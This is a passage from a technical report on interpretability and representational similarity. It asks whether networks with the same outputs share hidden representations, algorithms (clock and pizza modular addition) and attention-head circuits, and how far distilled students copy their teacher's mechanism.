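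Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how weight changes that preserve a network's output can alter its hidden layer, for networks with one hidden layer. Their analysis covers the symmetries described earlier for such networks, such as rescaling and cloning, and some others. However complicated the weight change, its effect on the hidden layer is always some combination of adding, duplicating and rescaling features, where a feature is one unit's activity across the inputs.

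Adding a feature is the most disruptive of these, as the XOR networks A and B from the start of the report show. We can add the unit ReLU(10 − 10a) to A and a copy of A's first unit, ReLU(a + b), to B. Both new units have an output weight of zero, so neither affects the output. The table lists the inner products for each pair of Boolean inputs.

| Pair of inputs | A | A with extra unit | B with extra unit |
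|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation with A | 1 | −0.4 | 1 |

RSA normally leaves out each input's inner product with itself. The enlarged B is then identical to A under RSA, even though the two networks give different outputs at (0.5, 0.5). The enlarged A computes exactly the same function as A, but its RSA correlation with A is negative.

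Theiss and colleagues found the same pattern starting from trained networks. Gradient descent produced six different two-unit ReLU solutions to XOR, which fall into two groups that compute different functions. Similarity matrices from different groups were nearly uncorrelated. They then enlarged the networks and obtained nearly uncorrelated matrices from networks that computed the same function and highly correlated matrices from networks that computed different functions.

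Wider networks can hold more of these extra features. For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues proved that the range of possible similarity scores against a fixed reference grows with each added hidden unit until it reaches a limit, and that this limit doesn't depend on the network's function. The limits are normally −1 and 1 if the number of inputs compared is at most one more than the number of coordinates in each input. With 100 photographs, for example, 4,949 extra hidden units are enough to bring the score as close as we like to −1 or 1.

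Requiring the smallest sum of squared weights removes most of this freedom. A disconnected unit still adds to that sum, and the extra unit in A adds 200 to a sum that is otherwise 10. Under certain conditions, which all six XOR solutions meet, the enlarged networks with the smallest sum all have the same similarity matrix. In that matrix, each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, pushes networks toward this minimum but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

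Networks with the same outputs can also develop very different representations without anyone designing them to. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its color, so one picture shows the network's output on every input, and each hidden unit's activity also forms a picture. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search. The researchers trained another with SGD to draw the same skull. In the evolved network, the hidden units' pictures looked like sensible parts of the design. In the trained one, information about a single part was split among disconnected pieces and mixed with information about other parts. These are toy networks, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that all networks trained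 with SGD are this disorganized.

### The last layer of a language model

A language model turns a text x into a final hidden vector f(x), and its output layer has a fixed vector g(y) for each token y. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Many classifiers have the same form, with classes in place of tokens. If we pick a reference token y₀, then

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

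The left side depends only on the output probabilities, so each token gives one linear equation for the hidden vector. If the vector has m coordinates, m tokens are enough to determine it, as long as their differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent.

A second model might have a hidden vector f′(x) of the same length and give the same probabilities for every text. Its equations would then have the same left sides and differ only in the coefficients on the right. Solving the equations gives f(x) = Af′(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every text. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved this result for a broad family of models. The result requires a "diversity condition", meaning that the hidden vectors and the differences between token vectors must each span all m dimensions. GPT-2 can easily meet this condition because it has about 50,000 tokens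 and far fewer hidden coordinates, but a classifier with ten classes and hundreds of hidden coordinates can't.

The two models can have different architectures before the last layer, including different numbers of layers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) extended the result to output layers with biases, where the two hidden vectors may also differ by a constant shift.

This matters for probes, the simple classifiers researchers train to detect a property from hidden activity. If a linear probe can tell from one model's last layer whether a text is in English, then some linear probe can do so equally well in any model with the same probabilities. The second probe will be different because it has to account for the matrix A. This matrix can also stretch the representation, which changes lengths and angles, so the two models' similarity matrices may differ, as they do in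 D and E.

A model that violates the diversity condition could carry information in its last layer that never affects its outputs. Suppose the last coordinate of g(y) is the same for every token. The last coordinate of f(x) then adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't change the probabilities, so it can be any function of the text. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, proved that equal probabilities determine only the part of the hidden vector that affects them, again up to a linear map. Their result also covers models whose hidden vectors have different numbers of coordinates. Under further conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with a given set of probabilities or in none.

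### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

Two trained models almost never assign exactly the same probabilities. Their difference is commonly measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighting each outcome by the first model's probability for it. Outcomes to which the first model assigns very low probabilities therefore have little effect on the divergence. But the equations for the hidden vector use the logarithms without this weighting.

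Suppose one model looks at a picture of a truck and assigns probabilities of 0.9999 to "truck", 0.00009 to "ship" and 0.00001 to "horse". A second model swaps the probabilities for "ship" and "horse". The KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.0002, but their log-probabilities for "ship" and "horse" each differ by 2.2. If both small probabilities were 1,000 times smaller, the divergence would shrink about 1,000-fold, but the log-probabilities would still differ by 2.2.

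Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models' outputs can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their hidden vectors. In their construction, each label has a cluster of hidden vectors, and the second model arranges the clusters in a different order. Lengthening the token vectors makes both models more confident in the same labels, so their probabilities converge while the clusters stay where they are. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the models' mean canonical correlation stayed at about 0.001. This score is 1 if two representations are linear transformations of each other and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

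The researchers saw a similar rearrangement in real classifiers. They repeatedly trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a final hidden vector of only two coordinates so that they could plot it. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, but between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had nearly the same loss on new images, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. The KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their output probabilities were not close. The experiment therefore shows only that equally good classifiers can have different representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's.

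### Distances that do guarantee similarity

Nielsen and colleagues also found a measure of closeness that does imply similar representations, the log-likelihood variance distance. For each label, we take the logarithm of its probability in each model and divide it by a measure of how much that model's log-odds for the label vary across inputs. We then subtract one model's value from the other's and calculate the standard deviation of the difference across inputs. The distance is the largest such value over all labels, or over all inputs if we exchange the roles of inputs and labels. (It also includes two smaller terms that make it a proper distance.)

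If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' last layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of hidden coordinates. Dissimilarity ranges from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two coordinates and about 0.00065 for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small. The CIFAR-10 networks were 1.55 apart, too far for the guarantee to be useful. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had smaller distances between them and more similar representations, even where the guarantee didn't apply.

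A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), used a simpler measure. Logits are a model's scores before it converts them into probabilities, here shifted to average zero for each input. The logit distance is the root mean squared difference between two models' logits. When it is small enough, the mean canonical correlation must be close to 1.

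A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if every probability stays above some floor τ. Even then, the squared logit distance can be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001, which normally counts as an excellent match, would guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 23,000.

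The researchers then trained students to minimize either the KL divergence from a teacher (the usual method of distillation) or the squared logit distance.

| Data | Student matches | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, 7 classes | Probabilities (KL) | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Artificial points, 7 classes | Logits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Probabilities (KL) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
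| CIFAR-100 photographs | Logits | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Bird images, 33 classes | Probabilities (KL) | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Bird images, 33 classes | Logits | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The bird images also came with labels for attributes such as crest color. A linear probe on the teacher's last layer identified the attribute 92% of the time. Probes were right 72% of the time on students trained to match logits, but only 6% of the time on students trained with KL. Guessing would be right 3% of the time. An auditor who probed a KL student would wrongly conclude that the teacher didn't represent these attributes.

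On the artificial points and the bird images, the students trained on logits were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the experiment doesn't compare students that match the teacher equally closely. Part of the difference may be that training on logits worked better. Nielsen and colleagues haven't yet tested this on language models. The method also requires the teacher's logits or complete probabilities, so training on text alone isn't enough.

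### Earlier layers

The argument for the last layer works because only one linear step separates it from the output. With more layers in between, different hidden activity can produce the same final vector. The attack on two OpenAI models extracted only the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that going further is more a problem of identifiability than of finding a better algorithm. In a toy model, the paper shows that the last layer's activity determines what the preceding block of units does only on the inputs that block receives.

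Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, proved a guarantee for earlier layers that depends on how much the later layers distort distances. Suppose two networks have the same outputs, and the layers after a certain point stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The activity at that point is then the same in both networks, up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

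ε = c√(2L + L²),

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the networks. If the later layers preserve distances perfectly, L is 0 and so is the error. But the bound grows quickly at first. A distortion of only 1% already allows an error of 0.14c.

Many networks are far from preserving distances. B's hidden activity is (0, 1) for one input and (1, 0) for another, but its output is 1 for both, so the output layer shrinks the distance between them to zero. No finite L allows that, so the theorem doesn't apply. The same happens when a classifier represents two pictures of cats differently in an early layer but gives both the same output. Some common training techniques push networks toward preserving distances, but Nelson and colleagues note that the condition is difficult to test.

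### What similarity scores reveal about function

Researchers often treat a high similarity score as a sign that two networks process information the same way. Braun and colleagues tested this for linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear regression predicts one network's hidden activity from another's. They compared linear networks from different solution families, some with the same function and some with different ones. The scores were slightly higher on average when the functions matched, but they depended much more on the solution family. A network with a task-agnostic representation keeps information that its own task doesn't require, so its activity can predict that of networks with very different functions.

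A network's starting weights have a similar effect. In *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) trained linear networks on the same task until they had the same outputs on average. Whether their similarity matrices looked alike depended on the size of the random starting weights. In wide networks with large starting weights, even training on two different tasks led to similar matrices, because the hidden layer hardly adapted to either task.

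A perfect score doesn't guarantee equal outputs either. If we swap D's two output connections, its outputs become x₂ and 4x₁, but its hidden layer doesn't change.

A low score can be more informative if the measure ignores all changes that preserve the outputs. If two language models meet the diversity condition and their final hidden vectors have the same number of dimensions, a mean canonical correlation below 1 proves that their probabilities differ for some text. The difference may only affect tokens that neither model would ever choose.

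A high score shows that both networks contain similar information, but either network might not use it. If we delete the disconnected unit from the enlarged B, B's outputs don't change, but every inner product between different inputs falls to zero and the resemblance to A disappears.

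## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

Two networks can have different hidden activity and still follow the same steps, so we need to compare more than activity to tell whether their algorithms match. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, which is small enough to test on every possible input. Networks that always add correctly can be described as using one algorithm or at least two, depending on how detailed the description is. In larger networks, where nobody can yet write down the whole algorithm, researchers have counted the components that carry an answer and found different counts in equally accurate models. Some theorems predict that networks will converge on the same internal parts, but those theorems assume more than equal accuracy.

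### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Each network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c. The networks described here give the correct answer for all 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs.

A network represents each number as a vector. In many networks, these vectors lie on circles, with the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. If k is 1, the numbers go around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. Other values of k put them in a different order. A network typically uses several circles.

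Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found a transformer that adds numbers by adding angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm:

1. Place a and b on the circle at the angles wa and wb.
2. Find the point at the angle w(a + b) by multiplying coordinates: cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and similarly for the sine.
3. Score each answer c by how close it is to that point: cos(w(a + b − c)).

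On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The second step multiplies one input by another, which attention layers can do. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with constant attention, which can only add the two vectors before passing them to the ReLU units. These networks learned what the researchers call the pizza algorithm:

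1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Find the midpoint between them. It lies inside the circle, at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the center.
3. Double the midpoint's angle and keep its distance.
4. Score each answer c by |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at an angle of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the center to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 30° again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of pizza. Doubling the angle gives the same answer for both slices.

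The ReLU units have to do the doubling. Zhong and colleagues point out that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and that two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how trained networks do it more accurately. Each hidden unit responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, and it most increases the scores of answers at twice that angle. With many units facing different directions, the sum of their contributions approximates an integral:

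∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle. Each unit acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. The researchers found this pattern in a network they studied closely and confirmed it in 150 others.

### Telling the two apart

Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm can't determine the sum from a circle on which a and b are exactly opposite, because their midpoint is the center whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers. No two of 59 evenly spaced points are exactly opposite, but for the most nearly opposite pairs, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is below 0.03. The network gets these pairs right by using other circles, on which the same two numbers are closer together.

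Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. Their "distance irrelevance" is the spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if the score depends mainly on the difference, as in the pizza formula. They also measured whether a small change to the vector for a affects the scores the same way as an equal change to the vector for b. In a pizza network it should, because the network first averages the two vectors.

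| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the effects of changing a and b (maximum 1) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 100% | 91% |

When the researchers removed all but one of the pizza network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

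The two networks give the same answer to every input, but their scores differ. Distance irrelevance depends only on the scores, so someone with black-box access could use it to tell the networks apart if they could see the scores. No number of queries would be enough to tell them apart from the answers alone.

Which algorithm a network learns depends largely on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention with constant attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm, those with mostly learned attention learned the clock algorithm, and the switch between them was sharp. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to switch to the clock algorithm. Some networks may combine the two, using some circles for the clock algorithm and others for the pizza algorithm.

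Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had circular representations. Some of the others represented the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left the algorithms of these networks for future work.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same algorithm in different ways. It calls this algorithm the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

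The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. Suppose we want to find a number modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. If its remainder is 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number from 0 to 90 belongs to both groups.

This doesn't work for 59, which is prime, but a circle can narrow down the answer in a similar way. On the pizza network's circle with k = 17, the neighbors of 0 are 7 and 52, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. A hidden unit that raises the score of 0 the most also raises the scores of 7 and 52, then 14 and 45, and so on around half the circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. A circle with a different k produces different groups, and the right answer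 is the number whose score goes up on every circle.

A network needs only a few circles to pick out the right answer. McCracken and colleagues proved a bound on how many it needs if their k's are chosen at random. By this bound, five circles are enough for a modulus of 59 to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by a tenth of the maximum score, and nine are enough for a modulus of 5,900. In trained clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, the number of circles also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

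McCracken and colleagues also replaced the inputs of hidden units with simple waves fitted to them. Networks with one to four layers usually kept their accuracy, although the later layers of transformers required waves in a + b as well as in a and b separately. Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers used far more circles than the rest, one for every available k, which makes 29 for a modulus of 59. The researchers don't know why adding a layer or learned vectors reduces the number so much.

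These results don't contradict those of Zhong and colleagues. The two kinds of network agree on some descriptions and disagree on others:

| Description | Same in clock and pizza networks? |
|---|---|
| The answer to each addition | Yes |
| The scores behind the answer | No |
| Several circles each narrow down the answer | Yes |
| How each circle combines a and b | No |

Even the label "pizza" depends on how much of the network we look at. Yip and colleagues note that the scores of a whole pizza network are closer to the clock formula than to the pizza formula. They attribute this to extra circles with twice the original k, which make up for the pizza algorithm's failures on nearly opposite pairs. Zhong and colleagues had seen these circles but thought they contributed little to the answer.

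A more abstract description applies to more networks but predicts less about each, so the right description depends on what we want to predict. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem description is detailed enough to rule out that a network has memorized a table of sums. But to predict which sums will go wrong when part of the network is damaged, we need to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

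### Counting the parts that carry an answer

Nobody has complete algorithms for language models to compare, so He and colleagues compared circuit sizes, meaning the smallest number of components that carry the answer. They found these sizes by transplanting activity between inputs. They used the same method on their 30 parity networks, which needed two, three or four hidden units.

They used the same method on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019, and on five models of the same design that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A second sentence repeats Mary's name instead, so the answer is "John". The researchers ran the model on one sentence but replaced the outputs of some heads with those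 heads' outputs on the other. The transplant succeeds if the model then gives the other sentence's answer a higher probability than the original answer.

All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The table shows how often transplants succeeded with the best choice of one, two or three heads, and how many heads were needed to exceed two thresholds.

| Model | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Size at 90% | Size at 95% |
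|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 38% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 48% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other five models need two. But GPT-2 small differs from them in its training data and recipe as well as its seed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. The other five differ only in their seeds, and their circuits are the same size at 90% but not at 95%. Raising the threshold from 90% to 91% would change the count for three of the six models.

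The threshold matters because success rates vary continuously while circuit sizes are whole numbers, so a tiny change in a success rate can change the size by one. In one model, the circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while task accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

The success rates in the table and the positions of the heads are more informative than the sizes. In four of the five models that differ only in seed, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10 (counting from 0). In the fifth, the heads are in layers 8 and 9. This suggests that these models perform the task in roughly the same place, though they split it between heads slightly differently.

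The researchers found a more stable difference among three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All three recall countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. At a 90% threshold, live interventions established that the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads and the others need exactly three each. It also needs one head fewer than the others at thresholds of 50% and 95%. But the models differ in size, so this doesn't show that training the same model twice would produce different circuits.

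Comparing circuit sizes doesn't prove whether two models use the same algorithm. If we split one head into two clones, the algorithm stays essentially the same, but a full transplant now has to include both heads. Circuits of equal size can also implement different algorithms, because two heads in one model could do something quite different from two heads in another. An auditor can still use circuit sizes to check whether findings about particular components carry over from one model to another.

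### The case for convergence

Most of the examples so far involve small networks or simple tasks, which might allow many solutions. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argued in 2024 that harder tasks have fewer solutions for a network of a given size, so networks that solve them should be more alike. They called this the contravariance principle. Yamins and Nayebi turned it into a set of theorems in *Contravariance Theory* (2026). They wanted to explain why artificial networks often resemble brains, but the theorems apply to any two networks that meet their assumptions.

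They call two layers weakly aligned if an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) turns one layer's activity into the other's without losing information. The layers are strongly aligned if their individual units match, up to reordering and rescaling. Here a layer's activity means the values that go into the nonlinearity.

Weak alignment in two consecutive layers can force strong alignment in the earlier one. Suppose two units in one network receive z₁ and z₂, while the corresponding units in another receive z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. These layers are weakly aligned. After the ReLU, however, the first network's activity bends where z₁ or z₂ is zero, and the second's bends where z₁ and z₂ are equal or opposite. An affine map can't move a bend, so if these bends affect the next layer, the networks can't be weakly aligned there. Weak alignment in both layers would therefore require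 the units in the earlier layer to match.

The harder the task, the more units must match. Yamins and Nayebi measure difficulty by m, the minimum number of units in the layer whose nonlinearity a network needs to solve the task. If the layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them have a match. A task that requires 80 of 100 units guarantees 80% alignment, and one that requires 5 guarantees only 5%.

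According to a further theorem, if the networks' last layers are weakly aligned, then the layer before them is strongly aligned, and so is each earlier layer, back toward the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The theorem assumes that no layer has redundant units and that the weights avoid certain exceptional values.

They also prove a version for transformers, in which attention and feed-forward layers each add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. If an affine map relates the two models' residual streams exactly at the last layer compared, then under the theorem's conditions one relates them at every earlier layer too. Every feed-forward unit that the task requires in one model has a counterpart in the other. So does every required attention head, with the same attention pattern and the same output up to that affine map. The coordinates of the residual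 stream itself don't have to match. The main conditions are:

- Each head and unit does something on the task that no other in the same model does.
- No head's work is divided among several heads in the other model.
- After we subtract the matched parts, what remains gives an affine relation between the earlier residual streams that loses no information.

This is the strongest argument for inferring mechanism from behavior in large models. The theorem requires last-layer alignment, and the previous section's result on language models with equal probabilities nearly establishes it. A gap remains because most models normalize the residual stream before the output layer, which discards its length. If the other conditions also held, an auditor could learn about one model's heads by studying the other's.

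Experiments support parts of the argument. Yamins and Nayebi note that the layers of image networks trained from different seeds are close to weakly aligned just before each nonlinearity and less so just after it. They also cite Ann Huang and colleagues, who found in 2025 that harder tasks made the activity of recurrent networks more similar across seeds but their weights less similar.

The assumptions are demanding, however. Two networks can be equally accurate without having aligned last layers. Clock and pizza networks, for example, give the same answers with different scores. The last layers of real models are also never exactly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version for ordinary layered networks that allows small errors, but the error can grow with every step back. If it doubles at each step, the squared error is about a million times larger after ten steps. Yamins and Nayebi haven't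 calculated the growth rates for any architecture.

Trained networks might also contain many redundant units, although Yamins and Nayebi suggest that they don't, because larger models keep performing better, which implies that they use the extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, and they say that pruning experiments would be needed to estimate how many units a task requires. The condition that heads don't share work is also doubtful, since the five models that differ only in seed seem to divide the same task between heads in different proportions.

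The exceptional weights may not be as rare as the theory implies. Yamins and Nayebi show that they have measure zero, but only by assuming that no family of exceptions fills an open set. The earlier rewritable network, ReLU(ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) − 1), seems to violate that assumption, because small changes to its weights don't remove the ambiguity. Even if exceptions are rare among all possible weights, training might favor them, and Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

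### Averaging separately trained networks

Another reason to expect convergence comes from averaging two networks' weights. The averaged network usually performs badly, but perhaps only because the two networks' hidden units are in a different order. For example, swapping the two hidden units of network B from the start of the report, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), doesn't change its function. But if we average the original weights with the swapped ones, the incoming weights cancel and the resulting network outputs 0 for every input. If we undo the swap first, averaging gives back the original network.

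Two networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low at every point on the straight line between their weights. The largest rise in loss along that line is the loss barrier. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most networks trained on the same task would be linearly connected if we put their hidden units in the right order. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues tested this in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) by reordering one network's units to match another's as closely as possible. They found essentially no barrier between very wide, separately trained image classifiers. They still found a barrier between narrower networks, and they constructed a small example in which no reordering removes the barrier.

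This is striking evidence that separate training runs can reach similar weights, but linear connection doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. Networks B and C both compute XOR, and halfway between them is the network

1.5 ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a + 0.5) − 0.5.

Every mixture of B and C gives the right output for all four Boolean inputs, so by this test there is no barrier between them. Yet B and C give different outputs at (2, 0), and they respond differently when we replace the activity of a hidden unit. Averaging A and B, by contrast, gives 0.75 instead of 0 for the input (1, 1), whichever way we pair their units.

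A barrier is also ambiguous, because we might not have found the right way to line up the networks. In transformers, for example, reordering can't undo the invertible maps inside attention heads. Even the best rotation Singh found left a barrier between the gauge twins trained with Adam.

Barriers are easier to interpret when the networks start from the same weights, because their units are then likely to stay in the same order. Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues studied this case in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), using text classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model. The classifiers fell into clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between them. On test sentences designed to distinguish strategies, one cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter, while another relied on simple rules about sentence structure. The researchers had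 measured the barriers on ordinary test data, so comparing the weights revealed a difference that an auditor could easily miss by checking accuracy on the same data.

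## Does distillation copy the teacher's mechanism?

A distilled student is more likely to resemble its teacher than a separately trained network is, because it learns from the teacher's outputs and sometimes starts with some of the teacher's weights. But training on outputs seems to pass on little of the teacher's mechanism, and students often fail to match even their teacher's answers. Researchers have found several of GPT-2's attention heads in its distilled student, DistilGPT2, but DistilGPT2 probably inherited them when its developers copied half of GPT-2's layers. Training a student directly on the teacher's internal activity passes on more of the mechanism, but requires knowing which parts of the teacher matter.

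### What the loss rewards

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the form of distillation that most later methods build on. The teacher and the student each turn an input into logits and then into probabilities. If p(j) and q(j) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for class or token j, the student minimizes

L = −τ² Σ p(j) log q(j), summed over all j.

For a given teacher, L is smallest when q equals p. Developers often add a second term that rewards the correct label. The temperature τ divides all the logits before the network converts them to probabilities. A teacher with logits of 8, 4 and 0 gives probabilities of 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03% at a temperature of 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 4. A higher temperature therefore gives unlikely answers more weight in the loss. At very high temperatures, minimizing L amounts to matching the logits. Nielsen and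 colleagues found that students trained to match logits had last layers more like their teacher's.

Like any training on outputs, this ignores how the student computes its answers, and it covers only the inputs in the distillation data.

### Matching the outputs

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues tested whether a student with enough capacity to match its teacher does so. They began with an easy case, in which the teacher was a small image network trained on only 200 handwritten digits. A student with the same architecture, trained on the teacher's outputs for hundreds of thousands of images, agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images. The teacher was wrong on about 15% of those images, so the student must have copied nearly all its mistakes.

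The result was very different for a larger network, ResNet-56, trained on photographs in 100 classes. A student with the same architecture never came close to 99% agreement, even with extra computer-generated images. With little distillation data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which was possible only because it had failed to copy the teacher. Stanton and colleagues also saw low agreement with other architectures, larger image sets and text. They identified optimization as a key cause. Training didn't find weights that made the student match the teacher, even on the distillation data. Students of the same width as their teacher had similar trouble in Martinelli and colleagues' weight-recovery experiments.

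Agreement between a student and its teacher is hard to interpret without a baseline. A network that is 95% accurate and one that is 75% accurate must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither learned from the other. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) therefore compares distilled students with two controls. One was trained on the labels alone, with the data in a different order. The other was distilled from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. In the main experiments, all these networks started from the teacher's initial weights, which should make it easier for the students to end up like the teacher.

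In one experiment with 200 classes of photographs, the independent network disagreed with the teacher on 15.3% of test images, and the distilled students on 15.1%. The teacher had fitted its training images almost perfectly, so its outputs on them added little to the labels. A second experiment used a teacher trained on randomly altered images, which it fitted less well. This time, distillation reduced disagreement from 19.6% to 13.6%. Yet the most accurate networks in both experiments were students of the fake teacher, probably because the uniform target discourages overconfidence. Higher accuracy after distillation therefore doesn't prove that the student learned anything specific to its teacher.

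When students did become more like their teachers, it was mostly by making the same mistakes. With the second teacher, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher got wrong, far more than on the rest. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider this a safety concern. Some of the imbalance is unavoidable, because accurate networks already agree on most of the images the teacher gets right. Shared mistakes can also help an auditor. If a student and its teacher make the same unusual errors and an independent network doesn't, the student probably learned them from the teacher.

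In the same study, higher temperatures reduced the similarity between student and teacher. But the study's loss formula leaves out the factor τ², so raising the temperature also weakens the teacher's signal, which may explain some of the effect.

### Do students rely on the same cues?

A student can match its teacher on the distillation data while relying on different features of the input. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) tested this with images that contained up to three cues to the right answer: a photograph, a picture of an item of clothing, and a box of random pixels whose position depended on the class. Removing or randomizing cues showed which ones a network used.

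When the box was in both the teacher's and the student's training data, both networks learned to use it and largely ignored the pictures. Students could also learn cues that their teachers hadn't learned. If the teacher's data contained the box but not the clothing, and the student's data contained both, the teacher could label the images by the box while the student learned to use the clothing.

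Wu and colleagues also trained teachers to compute parity on part of a string of bits. The students' training data included an easier cue. The students never learned the parity when the cue always matched it, but they did learn it, more slowly, when some examples lacked the cue. An auditor who tested a student that had relied on the cue only on examples like those it was trained on would see no sign that the teacher worked differently.

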